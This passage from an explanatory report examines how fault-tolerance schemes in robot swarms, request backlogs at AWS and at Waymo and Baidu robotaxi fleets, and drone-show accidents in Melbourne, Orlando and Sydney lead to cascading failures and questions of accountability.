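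To allow for f neighbours that send false values, a robot drops the f highest and f lowest values it receives. A false value is kept only if it lies between accurate values from other neighbours. The method needs little communication, because each robot sends one number per round. But it discards some accurate data, such as the 10 in the example, and it does not identify the faulty robot, which continues to send values.

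The method needs a well-connected network. The standard guarantee requires that, for any two non-overlapping groups of robots, at least one group contains a robot with 2f + 1 or more neighbours outside its own group. If one robot may be faulty (f = 1), that means three outside neighbours. With too few links, robots can fail to agree even when none is faulty. For example, one cluster of robots might hold the value 10 and another 20, with each robot linked to at most one robot in the other cluster. Each robot then discards any value from the other cluster because it is the most extreme one it receives, and the two clusters never agree.

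### Paying to send a report

Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023), in *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*, tried to stop faulty robots from reporting at all. Up to 24 small wheeled robots drove at random over black and white tiles and had to agree on the percentage of white ones, which was 25%. Together they maintained a blockchain, a shared logbook that every robot stores and that changes only with the agreement of a majority. A program in the logbook, known as a smart contract, managed the reports:

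1. A robot pays 40 tokens to submit its estimate.
2. Once there are as many estimates as robots, the contract rejects any that are more than 20 percentage points from the current average. It averages the rest to get the new value. (The first round has no filter.)
3. Robots with accepted estimates get their 40 tokens back, plus an equal share of the tokens from rejected ones.

If the contract rejects 3 estimates out of 16, the other 13 robots gain about 9 tokens each. Every robot also receives a basic income of 20 tokens, at intervals that double each time. This income lets all the robots report at first, but a robot whose estimates the contract keeps rejecting soon runs out of tokens.

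With no faulty robots, the median error was 0.6 percentage points. When nine of the 24 robots always reported 0% white tiles, it stayed below 2.2 points, in five runs with real robots and 20 in simulation. A plain mean would have been about 9 points too low. A robot that always reports 0% need not be malicious. Strobel and colleagues explain that its wheels may be spinning on a black tile, or a loose screw may have shifted its floor sensor. A robot that cannot move may therefore send the swarm false data as well as hold it back.

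Without signatures, a group would need 28 robots to tolerate nine that send false messages. These robots signed their messages, so a different limit applied, and the logbook would become unreliable if more than half of them were faulty. The trials did not test that limit, because the faulty robots were always a minority and their only fault was to send wrong estimates.

In a simulation with 120 robots, each sent about 5 kilobytes of extra messages a second while in contact with others, less than 1% of what its Wi-Fi could carry. The delay is a bigger problem. A new entry in the logbook takes around 15 seconds or more, which is fine for counting tiles but far too slow for avoiding a collision. The scheme also penalised some healthy robots. In one run with 18 healthy robots, two sent inaccurate estimates early on, after only a few readings. As a result, they earned far fewer tokens than the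 rest and could report less often.

Later designs also require a deposit. In *Swarm Oracle* (2025), robots stake a fixed fraction of their reputation tokens on each report, and the contract groups similar reports together. A decision requires more than two thirds of all the tokens that the swarm could stake at that rate. Robots in the majority gain tokens, and the others lose some. Because both systems reward agreement with the group, a lone robot that is the first to detect a real change could lose its deposit for an accurate report. Strobel and colleagues acknowledge that a changing environment would require a more sophisticated contract.

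### Who can vouch for a report

A signature shows which robot sent a report, but not whether the report is true. A robot suspected of a fault can report the commands it sent to its motors, and a neighbour can report whether it moved. If their reports conflict, some systems consult a third robot. The tests of O'Keeffe and colleagues provide better evidence, because the suspected robot has to perform the disputed function while another robot observes it. But the observer may also be faulty, and the rest of the swarm receives the result only as another report.

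Vouching is harder when robots can join and leave. The 3f + 1 rule and majority votes depend on knowing how many separate robots there are. In a Sybil attack, one attacker creates many identities and gets a vote for each. Strobel and colleagues avoided this by fixing the membership at the start. For open swarms, they suggest that the members or the robots' owners could decide who joins.

Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO*, show how the 2023 filter can fail in an open swarm. They started with eight simulated robots, half of them faulty, and added only healthy ones. The faulty robots pulled the average towards zero, and the filter, which was set to 10 points, then rejected accurate estimates from the healthy newcomers.

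A lying robot can also exploit the filter by reporting 9 points below the current average, just inside the limit. The damage is limited in a closed swarm. If a share b of the reports are false in this way and the rest are accurate, the average settles at 25 − 9b/(1 − b), which is 22% when a quarter of the robots lie. Once liars make up slightly more than half, accurate reports are outside the limit and the average can fall towards zero. The filter does not prevent liars from reaching that share in an open swarm.

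Zakir and colleagues replaced the public filter with a vote. About every eight minutes, or when the contract prompts them, the robots check recent estimates and submit lists of suspects. The swarm removes any robot that appears on at least half of the lists. It admits new robots only when it removes others, which slows a Sybil attack. Newcomers must contribute a set number of valid estimates before they can vote. Faulty robots vote too, and in the simulations they accused the robots whose estimates were closest to the average.

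When a new robot needed ten valid estimates before it could vote, instead of one, the swarm caught a similar or larger share of the faulty robots and removed fewer healthy ones. Robots whose false reports stayed just inside the old limit were harder to catch, and the swarm removed more healthy robots when they were present. In the experiment that began with such robots already in the swarm, about a third of the members remained faulty.

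In this system, each robot keeps its method of choosing suspects secret so that liars cannot learn how to avoid detection. The secrecy also makes mistakes harder to challenge. If a swarm expels a company's healthy robot, the company can see that the robot was on half of the lists, but not why. The people who set the voting threshold and the waiting period could explain those choices. They could hardly claim not to know that healthy robots might be expelled, since their own simulations would have shown how often this happens.

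## Requests for help that overload the helpers

A unit that correctly reports a problem still needs another unit or a person to respond. If hundreds of units request help at once, the helpers fall behind, and the waiting units can do more damage than the original problem. This happened to Amazon's storage servers in April 2011 and to Waymo's driverless taxis in San Francisco in December 2025, and both times most of the units were working as designed.

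### Amazon's storage nodes in April 2011

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents storage and computing power to other companies. Its Elastic Block Store keeps customers' data in volumes, which work like hard disks, and copies each volume to more than one server, or node. If a node loses contact with the node that holds its copy, it treats the other node as failed, searches for free space elsewhere and makes a new copy there. The customer can't use the volume in the meantime, but finding space normally takes milliseconds.

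AWS's *Summary of the Amazon EC2 and Amazon RDS Service Disruption* (2011) traces the failure to a routine network upgrade in one Availability Zone, which AWS designs to fail separately from the rest of its region. At 12:47 a.m. Pacific time on 21 April, engineers moving traffic off a main router mistakenly sent it to a backup network that was too small to carry it. Many nodes lost contact with all the others. When the engineers reversed the change, these nodes all began searching for space at once. In effect, each had raised a false alarm about another node, because the fault was in the network. The free space soon ran out, leaving the nodes that had found none searching in a loop and about 13% of the zone's volumes stuck.

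The trouble reached other zones through the control plane, a region-wide service that handles requests such as creating a volume. It has a limited number of threads, and each thread handles one request at a time. Requests to create volumes in the full zone could not succeed, but each held its thread until a long time-out expired. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten requests arrive every second. If each takes a tenth of a second, they occupy one thread on average, but if each waits a minute before timing out, they occupy 600. Once all its threads were occupied, the control plane began to reject requests for healthy zones too. It recovered at 2:50 a.m., ten minutes after engineers turned off volume creation in the affected zone.

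The searching nodes hardly slowed down when they found no space, and their many connection attempts triggered a rare software bug that crashed some of them. Each crash left more volumes needing a new copy. By 5:30 a.m. the control plane was overloaded again, and at 8:20 engineers began disconnecting it from the failing group of nodes. At 11:30 they found a way to stop the futile searches without blocking the nodes' other traffic. By then the crashes had left another 5% of the zone's volumes stuck, but enough others had recovered to keep the total at 13%.

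The group was now stable but still full. To protect data, AWS does not reuse a crashed node until everything on it has a safe copy, so staff had to physically move spare servers from elsewhere in the region. The block on searches then slowed the recovery by making it hard for the old nodes to connect with the new ones. Large amounts of new space came online at about 2 a.m. on 22 April, and by 12:30 p.m. AWS had restored all but 2.2% of the zone's volumes. It never recovered 0.07% of the volumes in a consistent state.

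Customers who had spread their applications over several zones mostly stayed online. But 2.5% of the databases with a live copy in a second zone failed to switch over automatically, because the sequence of failures triggered another unknown bug. The control plane was also overloaded when customers most needed to replace stuck volumes, so they had difficulty creating replacements in healthy zones.

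### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. They can usually cross without help, but sometimes a car sends a request to a remote human agent to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the reply.

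Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But so many requests for confirmation came at once that the agents fell behind, and some cars waited at junctions for an answer.

In a filing to the state's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Requests for help rose far above their usual level at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55. The cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, and in over 96% of cases they later drove on by themselves. Waymo notes that some of these stops had causes other than dark signals, such as traffic. Even if all of them had happened at dark signals,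 the cars would have made more than three-quarters of the 7,000 crossings without a two-minute stop.

The rest were enough to obstruct emergency services. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, and a third delayed a city bus or tram by 41 minutes.

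Waymo's hotline for emergency crews also had a backlog. The city's dispatchers called it 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Follow-up calls added to the hotline's load. A dispatcher first asked Waymo to move the car blocking the ambulance at 5:28 p.m., and the city had to call again at 5:55 to ask when someone would arrive.

The backlog of confirmation requests does not explain every blocked road. Waymo says its cars had no notable problems at dark signals in the first hours, but the first firefighters to reach the burning substation, at 2:20 p.m., found a Waymo car in the way and had to move it. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service. Cars that have stopped taking passengers still have to leave the streets, and Waymo let trips in progress continue. SFMTA also acknowledges that it is hard to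 separate the harm caused by the cars from that caused by the power cut.

Waymo had few people to answer the requests. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. If all 829 cars in the blackout had sent a request at the same moment, each of 70 agents would have had about 12 to answer, besides requests from other cities. About half of the agents work in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The agents advise the car but do not steer it. Only a US-based response team could move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

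### How the backlog grows

Cars waiting for a helper form a queue. If λ requests arrive per minute and the helpers can answer μ per minute, the backlog grows by λ − μ requests per minute whenever λ is larger than μ. A new request then waits roughly as many minutes as the number of requests in the backlog divided by μ.

A hypothetical fleet has 600 cars and 20 agents who answer their requests for help. Each agent needs one minute per request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. On a normal day, each car asks for help once an hour, which makes 10 requests a minute and leaves half of the agents idle. In a blackout, each moving car asks three times an hour. That makes 30 requests a minute at first, so a backlog starts to grow by 10 cars a minute.

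The queue grows more slowly as it gets longer, because a waiting car sends no new requests. With n cars stopped, the other 600 − n send (600 − n)/20 requests a minute. When n = 200, this rate is 20 a minute, which is as many as the agents can answer. The queue therefore stabilises only when a third of the fleet is standing still.

| Minutes since requests tripled | Cars stopped | Wait before an agent answers a new request |
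|---|---|---|
| 10 | 87 | 3 min |
| 20 | 131 | 6 min |
| 30 | 158 | 7 min |
| 60 | 191 | 9 min |

No car or agent in this example has made a mistake. The agents are all working at full speed, and an hour earlier they had twice the capacity they needed. If the request rate returned to normal after that hour, they would still need about 15 minutes to clear the queue.

The overload can be worse on real streets. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith noted in a piece for Stanford CIS that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others. An agent may then have to free one car before helping the next is of any use, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately. Stopped cars also slow the crews sent to retrieve them.

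Unlike the cars, Amazon's nodes were competing for space. Once the space was full, μ was close to zero, and the backlog could not clear until someone added servers.

### What the remedies cost

Units can be programmed to send fewer repeat requests. Suppose that in the example, 30 minutes into the blackout, each of the 138 cars in line resends its request every minute, and an agent needs three seconds to dismiss a duplicate. The duplicates would take up the full time of about seven agents, leaving 13 to answer real requests. Exponential back-off reduces the number of duplicates by having a unit double its waiting time after each failed attempt, for example from one minute to two, four and then eight. This slows recovery, because a unit that has just begun an eight-minute wait will not send another request until the wait ends, even if help becomes available sooner.

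After the April 2011 outage, AWS promised that nodes would wait longer between retries. It also decided that, after a large interruption, nodes should first try to reconnect to their old copies. This would have prevented most of the searches in April, when only the network had failed. But if the node holding the old copy is dead, the data goes longer without a replacement copy.

Rate limits protect the helpers by rejecting or delaying requests. AWS needed them in October 2025, when a software defect made DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on, unreachable in the Northern Virginia region. The disruption began at 11:48 p.m. on 19 October, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. Engineers had fixed the defect's effects on the database by 2:25 a.m., but the wider disruption lasted almost 12 hours longer, until 2:20 p.m., and the recovery caused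 much of that delay.

The system that manages AWS's physical servers holds a lease on each one, a temporary claim that it has to keep renewing. Many leases expired while the database was unreachable. When the database returned, the system tried to renew them all at once, and there were so many that attempts timed out before they finished and went back into the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". Suppose a system can process 100 attempts a minute and each attempt expires after five minutes. If more than 500 are in the queue, each new attempt expires before its turn, so the system stays fully busy without completing any.

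AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m. engineers limited incoming work and restarted some of the machines, which emptied their queues, and by 5:28 the system had renewed every lease. Because of the limit, AWS kept rejecting customers' requests to start new servers. AWS removed the last limits at 1:50 p.m.

Clearing that queue created another, because the new servers needed network settings and the system that distributes them also fell behind. Some servers went into service before their settings arrived and failed automatic health checks, even though the equipment was healthy. The checks repeatedly removed working capacity and restored it when the next check succeeded. False alarms can remove healthy units from a robot swarm in the same way. The repeated removals and restorations overloaded the checking system, which triggered an automatic switch that took more capacity away.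 Connection errors ended only after engineers turned off that switch at 9:36 a.m. AWS now plans to limit how much capacity failed checks can remove at one time and to set rate limits based on the length of the queue. In some future failure, however, the limit on removals could keep dead machines in service.

Limiting requests would do little to help Waymo, because a car that isn't allowed to ask for help stays at the junction. Waymo has to limit the number of cars instead. In the invented example, 400 moving cars would send exactly the 20 requests a minute that the agents can answer, so the company would have to take 200 off the road. It would do best to start early, while the cars can still reach a parking place. Waymo suspended its service almost an hour after the requests surged. It has since added an internal alert that detects a sudden rise in requests about dark signals.

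Spare capacity is the simplest remedy and often the most expensive. The example would need about 30 agents, plus a few more because requests arrive unevenly, and two-thirds of them would be idle on a normal day. AWS also increased its reserve of free storage after 2011. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to say when it would increase its capacity to respond, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. Paying a delivery company such as DoorDash to help with stalled cars also came up at the hearing, The Voice of San Francisco reports. Workers hired during a blackout would still have to travel through the same traffic.

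With local fallback, a unit takes a safe action without asking anyone. Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, and its product director, Chinmay Jain, told the hearing that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Local fallback is probably the most effective remedy, because it prevents requests. If it halved the requests in the example to 15 a minute, no backlog would form.

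The drawback is that nobody checks those crossings. If an agent would have told the car to wait in one case in 200, removing the 900 checks an hour would let four or five cars an hour go when they should not. Waymo's experience with thousands of crossings may show that the true rate is far lower, but the company has to know that rate before it removes the check. The fallback also depends on someone marking the right region, and a wrong mark would affect every car in that region.

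### The robotaxis that stopped in Wuhan

More helpers might have prevented most of the long stops in San Francisco, but it is not clear that they would have prevented the mass stoppage in Wuhan, China, on the evening of 31 March 2026. More than 100 robotaxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped on the city's roads. According to The Next Web (2026), they did not pull over, and some stood in the middle lanes of ring roads while traffic passed on both sides. Financial News (2026) reports that police received the first calls at 8:57 p.m. and that many passengers thought it too dangerous to get out.

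Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by system failure, police say* reports that Wuhan's traffic police attributed the stoppage to a "system failure", also translated as "system malfunction", and said they were still investigating the cause. No fuller official explanation appears to be public. Apollo Go's customer service gave inconsistent answers, neither of which is good evidence of the cause. One representative told City News Service that they knew of no widespread malfunction (*Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*), while EVMagz reports that others blamed "network abnormalities".

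So many cars stopping on one evening suggests a common cause, such as a shared server, network or software update, but the published facts don't rule out a cascade. If the cars had lost their network connection, a fallback that let them pull over without it would have reduced the danger. That fallback might not have helped if the fault was in the driving software, because the same software would have had to park the car.

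Either way, the stoppage itself caused a surge of requests for help. A passenger quoted in TechRadar's *I was stuck on the overpass with dump trucks all around me* called repeatedly, and everyone who answered said they had sent a specialist. After 10:30 p.m., the passenger's order was cancelled while the car was still on the overpass.

Police reported no injuries, and the cars were operating normally again by the next morning, according to ChinaEVHome's *Baidu-Backed Apollo Go Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Road in Wuhan After System Fault* (2026). The article also describes a crash involving an SUV and a stopped robotaxi, for which the authorities ruled that liability was shared. China responded by halting new licences for autonomous vehicles, according to S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*, so even companies whose cars had worked normally that evening could not get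 new licences.

### Who answered for the delays

AWS answered mainly to its customers. Eight days after the 2011 failure began, it published a detailed account, apologised, and gave ten days' free use to everyone with a running database or attached volume in the affected zone, whether or not the failure had affected them. The credit covered the price of those services, which could be far less than a business lost while its website was down. AWS identified a mistaken network change as the trigger but put most of its effort into making the storage system survive such mistakes. That seems right, since one such mistake should not be able to stop customers across a region from creating volumes.

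A service credit would not help people whom Waymo's cars delayed but who had no contract with the company, such as the patient waiting for the ambulance. Waymo had to answer to public bodies instead. At the March hearing, its incident-response manager, Sam Cooper, said that Waymo "takes full responsibility for the communication gaps" that evening. That statement covers the hotline and the delay in contacting the city, but not the blocked junctions. San Francisco's supervisors could question him but not penalise the company, because California regulates driverless fleets at state level.

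Waymo would also find it hard to claim that it could not have foreseen the hotline problem. SFMTA describes an earlier emergency, on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers called the same hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, and got an effective response only after the mayor sent a text message. Under Thompson's test, negligent ignorance is no excuse, and Waymo had six months to fix the line. It is less clear that Waymo should have foreseen the surge in confirmation requests, because the checks had worked in smaller outages.

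In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether driverless cars may use public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether they may carry paying passengers. Soon after the blackout, the CPUC said it was looking into what had happened, according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*, and in January it asked Waymo how many cars had stopped and for how long. At a conference on 9 January 2026, Waymo claimed that its data on stoppages was confidential, and it released the total three weeks later. SFMTA says the city still lacks the locations and durations of the stops, which it needs for emergency planning.

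SFMTA asked both regulators to require emergency plans from every operator, with joint exercises and updates as fleets grow. Waymo replied to the CPUC that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that the current rulemaking needed to address. A November 2024 decision already requires operators to report to the CPUC any stop of two minutes or more in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. The commission's latest proposal, *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026), deals with exemptions, permits, airports and vehicle design, and lists nothing on power cuts or stopped cars. The commission could vote on it as early as 8 October 2026.

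Neither regulator is known to have fined Waymo for the blackout. On 14 August 2026, staff at the CPUC (2026) approved a request Waymo filed in January. The approval lets Waymo expand in the Bay Area and Los Angeles and start service in Sacramento and San Diego, according to Engadget's *Waymo receives permission to offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego* (2026). If the fleet grows but the number of agents doesn't, the agents would fall behind sooner in the next blackout, unless local fallback reduces the number of requests each car makes.

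The DMV has gone further, announcing days after the blackout that it was drafting standards for how responsive remote staff must be, according to a report reposted by the blog Awesome Capital (2025). Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports that the DMV later adopted broad new regulations for autonomous vehicles, some effective immediately and others in stages. Sarah Boot, an industry lobbyist, described two of the duties that would start in July 2026, in coverage reposted by Awesome Capital (2026). Human operators must respond to emergency personnel within 30 seconds and, if told to move a car, do so within two minutes. Operators who miss either limit face a report to the DMV.

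Boot said companies had spent two years preparing for these rules, so the blackout can't have been the original reason for them. She was arguing against SB 1246, a bill by State Senator Dave Cortese that would add requirements for remote assistants, local technicians and manual controls that let someone at the scene move the car. California Senate Committee on Transportation's *Autonomous vehicles* (2026) analysed the bill in April. At the federal level, Senator Edward Markey published a report that found wide variation in remote operators' qualifications and response times. Senator Markey's office (2026) says he wrote to the federal road safety agency about it, and according to Axios, he asked the agency to investigate.

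The 30-second limit would have greatly helped the dispatcher who spent 53 minutes on the hotline. But as Boot describes it, the limit covers requests from emergency crews, and the backlog in San Francisco began with requests from the cars. A company could meet the limit by reserving a few agents for the hotline. That would leave fewer agents to answer the cars, so more cars would be stuck at junctions when the fire engines arrived.

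## Drone shows that fell on Melbourne, Orlando and Sydney

At a drone show, one or two pilots oversee hundreds of lit aircraft that form moving pictures in the night sky. By comparison, each of Waymo's remote agents might have had to help about a dozen robotaxis at once. Shows failed in front of crowds in Melbourne in July 2023, Orlando in December 2024 and Sydney in May 2026. In Melbourne the wind overpowered most of the fleet, and in Orlando the drones took off without the file containing their final flight paths. Sydney's operator blames a change in radio conditions. In Melbourne and Orlando, the pilots had only seconds to respond once the drones were in the air, and the best chances to prevent the accidents came before take-off.

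Operators call a drone-show fleet a swarm, though its drones need not coordinate with each other. Each flies its own preprogrammed route, a list of timed positions. In Melbourne the routes came within about 1.5 metres of each other, and the drones had no sensors to detect one another. A drone that was in the wrong place at a given time could therefore hit its neighbours, though it could not mislead them with a false message.

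### Melbourne: 500 drones in too much wind

The Australian Traffic Network, a media company that also ran drone shows, planned a ten-minute display over Victoria Harbour on 14 July 2023 to accompany a sports event at the nearby stadium. In *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), the national accident investigator, reconstructed the flight from a screen recording, flight logs and security camera footage.

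| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:30:15 | The pilot gives the launch command, and a ten-second countdown begins |
| About 18:30:40 | 45 drones show errors, 15 seconds after the first take-off |
| 18:31:05 | The pilot warns people nearby that drones might fall on them |
| 18:31:11 | The fleet automatically starts to move out over the harbour |
| About 18:31:40 | More than half of the drones show errors |
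| 18:31:43 | The pilot's first command to hold position fails, because no drones are selected |
| 18:31:48 | The second command reaches every drone that is still connected |
| 18:32:30 to 18:32:50 | The control computer loses contact with almost 400 drones |
| About 18:40 | The last working drone lands |

The harbour took 427 of the 500 drones, and divers recovered 236 of them.

The common cause was the wind. The manufacturer, Damoda, set a limit of 8 metres per second, which the wind passed within seconds of take-off. It reached 18.5 metres per second as the fleet moved out. The drones ran their motors at full power and tilted by as much as 53 degrees, but they still drifted. At one point, 397 were reporting that they were too far from their planned positions. The ATSB ruled out a faked satellite signal and a hijacking of the fleet, because the positions on the screen matched the camera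 footage and the logs contained no unexplained commands.

The wind would have pushed any of these drones off course even if it had been flying alone. The collisions then cascaded, because each drone pushed out of position endangered the next. Cameras recorded drones from the upper layers falling into the lower ones. At least 11 drones crossed the geofence, a virtual boundary around the show. A drone that crosses it automatically turns back, and if it stays outside, its motors shut off. Other drones tried to return or to land on the water below them.

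The wind probably destroyed far more drones than the collisions did. The ATSB's summary attributes most of the descents to fail-safe modes, but the detailed evidence in the same report suggests a different cause. Most drones were still displaying the pilot's command to hold position when the computer lost contact with them. Damoda concluded that their motors could no longer keep them up, so they sank slowly into the harbour. Collision sensors might have saved some of the fleet, but not the drones whose motors lacked the power to stay up.

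The pilot had no good command left by then. The drones could not hold position in that wind, and ordering the whole fleet back to the launch site would probably have caused many collisions because the drones could not see each other. Drones that had lost contact could not receive any command. The best chance to stop was in the half-minute between the first 45 errors and the move over the harbour, while the fleet was still above the launch site. But the software began that move automatically unless someone intervened. The company has since added several points in the launch sequence where the pilots must decide whether to continue.

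### The wind speed on the pilot's screen

Throughout the flight, the control software displayed the wind speed in the upper right corner of the screen. It calculated the figure from the drones' tilt, motor speed and drift. Neither the pilot nor the copilot knew the display existed.

The readout was new in version 3 of the software, which Damoda supplied in April 2023 with a second batch of drones. Damoda's Australian agent had trained the company's pilots when the first batch arrived. For version 3, the pilots received a document about installation and some of the changes, and learned the rest by trying it out. A colleague who knew about the readout pointed it out to the pilot after the accident. The pilot told investigators that they would probably have ended the show if they had seen the wind pass the limit. The company did not require a new proficiency check when software changed, and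 this pilot's next one was not due until October 2024.

The software gave no alarm when the wind passed the limit, and its error display made it hard to see that many drones had the same problem. It sorted errors into three colours: red for those that needed immediate action, orange for those that made a drone return automatically, and blue for those the pilot only had to monitor. A drone too far from its planned position was marked blue. That is reasonable for one drone, which may have met a gust and will soon recover, but when hundreds report the error together, the most likely cause is something that affects them all, such as the wind. The copilot noticed more than 50 of these errors within half a minute of the launch command, but neither crew member connected them with the wind.

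The emergency procedures were also written for single drones. If a drone reported an autopilot failure, the pilot had to order it to return and, if that failed, fly it back manually. This pilot had never seen more than one such failure at a time and now had up to ten. Over 400 drones were showing errors. The pilot had 42 seconds between the successful hold command and the start of the mass loss of contact, or about a tenth of a second for each drone with an error. One person can supervise 500 drones only by treating them as a single aircraft, so the pilot mainly needs information about what the drones have in common.

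The crew last measured the wind 13 minutes before launch, when it was 7 metres per second at ground level, just under the limit. The pilot pointed out that they had not measured it at the height of the show, and the copilot replied that they only needed to get the fleet off the ground. The company's wind plan allowed them to send up a single drone first to test conditions. But the plan was an appendix to the event plan, neither checklist mentioned it, and the pilot and copilot both said they had not known it was there.

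The pilot also had little time to think about wind. Moving the show away from a boat's mast in the flight path took 18 of the last 30 minutes, because the pilot had never used that function. Someone familiar with it would have needed about five. The copilot was the company's chief remote pilot but had flown only one show in the previous six months. The harbour authority had given them a 15-minute slot and refused to move it to a later time. The company's new chief executive had travelled to see the show. The last checklist item was about the pilot's confidence. The pilot answered "terrified" and launched about a minute later.

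Moving the show also broke two safety limits. Its planned height rose to 126 metres, above the 120 metres the company was permitted. The safety zone between the show and a public jetty was 47 to 54 metres wide, but a show at 120 metres needed 70 metres, or more than 100 in the wind that the drones met. The ATSB found that these breaches did not contribute to the accident, but they left a smaller safety margin for the public if a drone flew towards people.

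### Orlando: a file the drones never received

On 21 December 2024, a drone hit a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest at a holiday show over Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida. He needed open-heart surgery. The wind was light, about 3 metres per second, and the sky was clear. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, set out the sequence in its *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, which is based partly on what the pilot and the operator, Sky Elements, reported:

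1. About five of the 500 drones would not accept launch data.
2. The crew worked on the Wi-Fi access points, and about five minutes before the show all 500 drones were on the network.
3. The crew restarted the whole fleet to put it into "show ready" mode.
4. All the drones then showed green except two, which the crew removed.
5. The other 498 took off, but their layers did not rise evenly.
6. On the way to the first picture, drones shifted position and height, and some collided.

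The file with the final flight paths had never gone out to the fleet. The preliminary report does not say that the restart caused this, and someone may have skipped the step while dealing with the network. If a restart can clear the flight paths, the software should block a launch until it has sent them again. If a person forgot to send them, a second person should check that the step has been done.

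The NTSB does not say whether the restart was a routine step that the crew would have taken anyway. It matters in either case, because restarting the whole fleet also changes the drones that were working. Earlier checks may no longer hold, so the crew has to repeat them for all 500 drones. In Orlando, they had about five minutes left. The green lights evidently did not confirm that a drone had its final flight path. The crew used them to remove two drones with visible problems, but the rest had a problem that the lights did not show. Leaving out the original five drones would have removed 1% of the show's lights.

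Sky Elements' review of the flight logs found that the whole show was also rotated by 7 degrees, which put the geofence too close to the audience. The fence setting was 5 metres instead of the company's standard 1 metre, which reduced the safety area further. According to FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026), the NTSB's final report of 15 September 2026 found that the show was misaligned by 59 feet (18 metres) and that the pilot had not updated the geofence before take-off.

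The drone that hit the boy was in the air for less than a minute. It climbed to about 42 metres, hovered and then fell after detecting an impact. It reached as much as 106 kilometres an hour before it crossed the fence and was travelling at about 72 when it hit him. A geofence can turn a working drone round or shut off its motors, but it does not stop a falling one. At 106 kilometres an hour, a drone would cover the missing 18 metres in about 0.6 seconds.

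After the collisions, the pilot let the show continue. He told investigators that pausing it and recovering the drones would take several steps and could create new hazards, so he judged it safest for the audience to let the drones finish their routes. According to the final report, he had lost control of 43 drones, leaving about 455 in the air. They completed the show and landed without further accidents.

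There is a good case for the pilot's decision. In Melbourne, the fleet-wide return command would probably have caused collisions, and the Orlando drones were already flying routes that would bring them down. Stopping the show would probably not have helped the boy either, because the drone hit him so soon. But the pilot did not yet know why the layers had risen unevenly. He was relying on the remaining flight paths while something was wrong with the fleet, above a crowd and with a smaller safety area than he thought. The other drones landed safely, so his decision turned out well, but that does not show the risk was small. His decision would have been easier to judge if the company had settled in advance when and how a pilot should stop a show.

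The decision to launch is harder to defend. The pilot, who had flown about 300 shows in three years, told investigators that delaying the start by five or ten minutes to repeat his checklist might have changed the outcome.

### Sydney: a fail-safe over the water

The latest accident involved a fleet about twice as large as those in Melbourne and Orlando. On 25 May 2026, during the Vivid Sydney festival, 89 of about 1,000 drones came down in and around Darling Harbour. Nobody reported an injury. The operator, Skymagic, told SBS News that the cause was an "unforeseen change in the radio frequency", which made the drones' positions less accurate. Some then made fail-safe landings.

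Bored Panda's *Sydney Drone Show Disaster Caught On Video* has the fullest version of Skymagic's statement. The company says its pilots immediately sent a stop command that held the fleet still in the air, assessed the situation, and then ordered the unaffected drones to return home. If this account is right, fleet-wide commands worked better here than in Melbourne, where the drones lacked the power to stay still. It also suggests that the fail-safe landings worked as intended. A drone without an accurate position fix may hit its neighbours if it keeps flying. Landing at once limits that risk, although a drone that lands in a harbour is usually lost.

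Press reports and *Earth-Bound* (Nelson, 2026) described the accident as a cascading failure. Skymagic's explanation is that one change in radio conditions affected many drones separately, which would make it a common-cause failure. Either could be true. Nobody has published evidence that one drone's failure led to another's, or an explanation of why the radio change affected some drones but not the other 900 or so.

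The company said that no drones breached the show's safety boundary, and a festival spokesperson said that, to their knowledge, none landed outside the exclusion zone. But Cove reports in *Vivid Sydney drone shows cancelled after Cockle Bay crash* that six landed on boardwalks and a bridge. All three accounts can be true if the organisers had closed those places to the public. If they hadn't, luck also helped prevent injuries.

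Skymagic called the change "unforeseen", but it may still be that the company should have foreseen it. In Melbourne, the Australian Traffic Network set up a spectrum analyser before its show to check for radio interference, so drone-show operators already knew of the risk. Under Thompson's test, ignorance is an excuse only if it is not negligent. Whether Skymagic was negligent depends on how the Sydney crew monitored radio conditions after take-off and whether any reasonable check would have detected the change. Skymagic said it had tested the drones, rehearsed the show and carried out pre-flight checks. It saw no early sign of foul play but said it was still investigating all possibilities.

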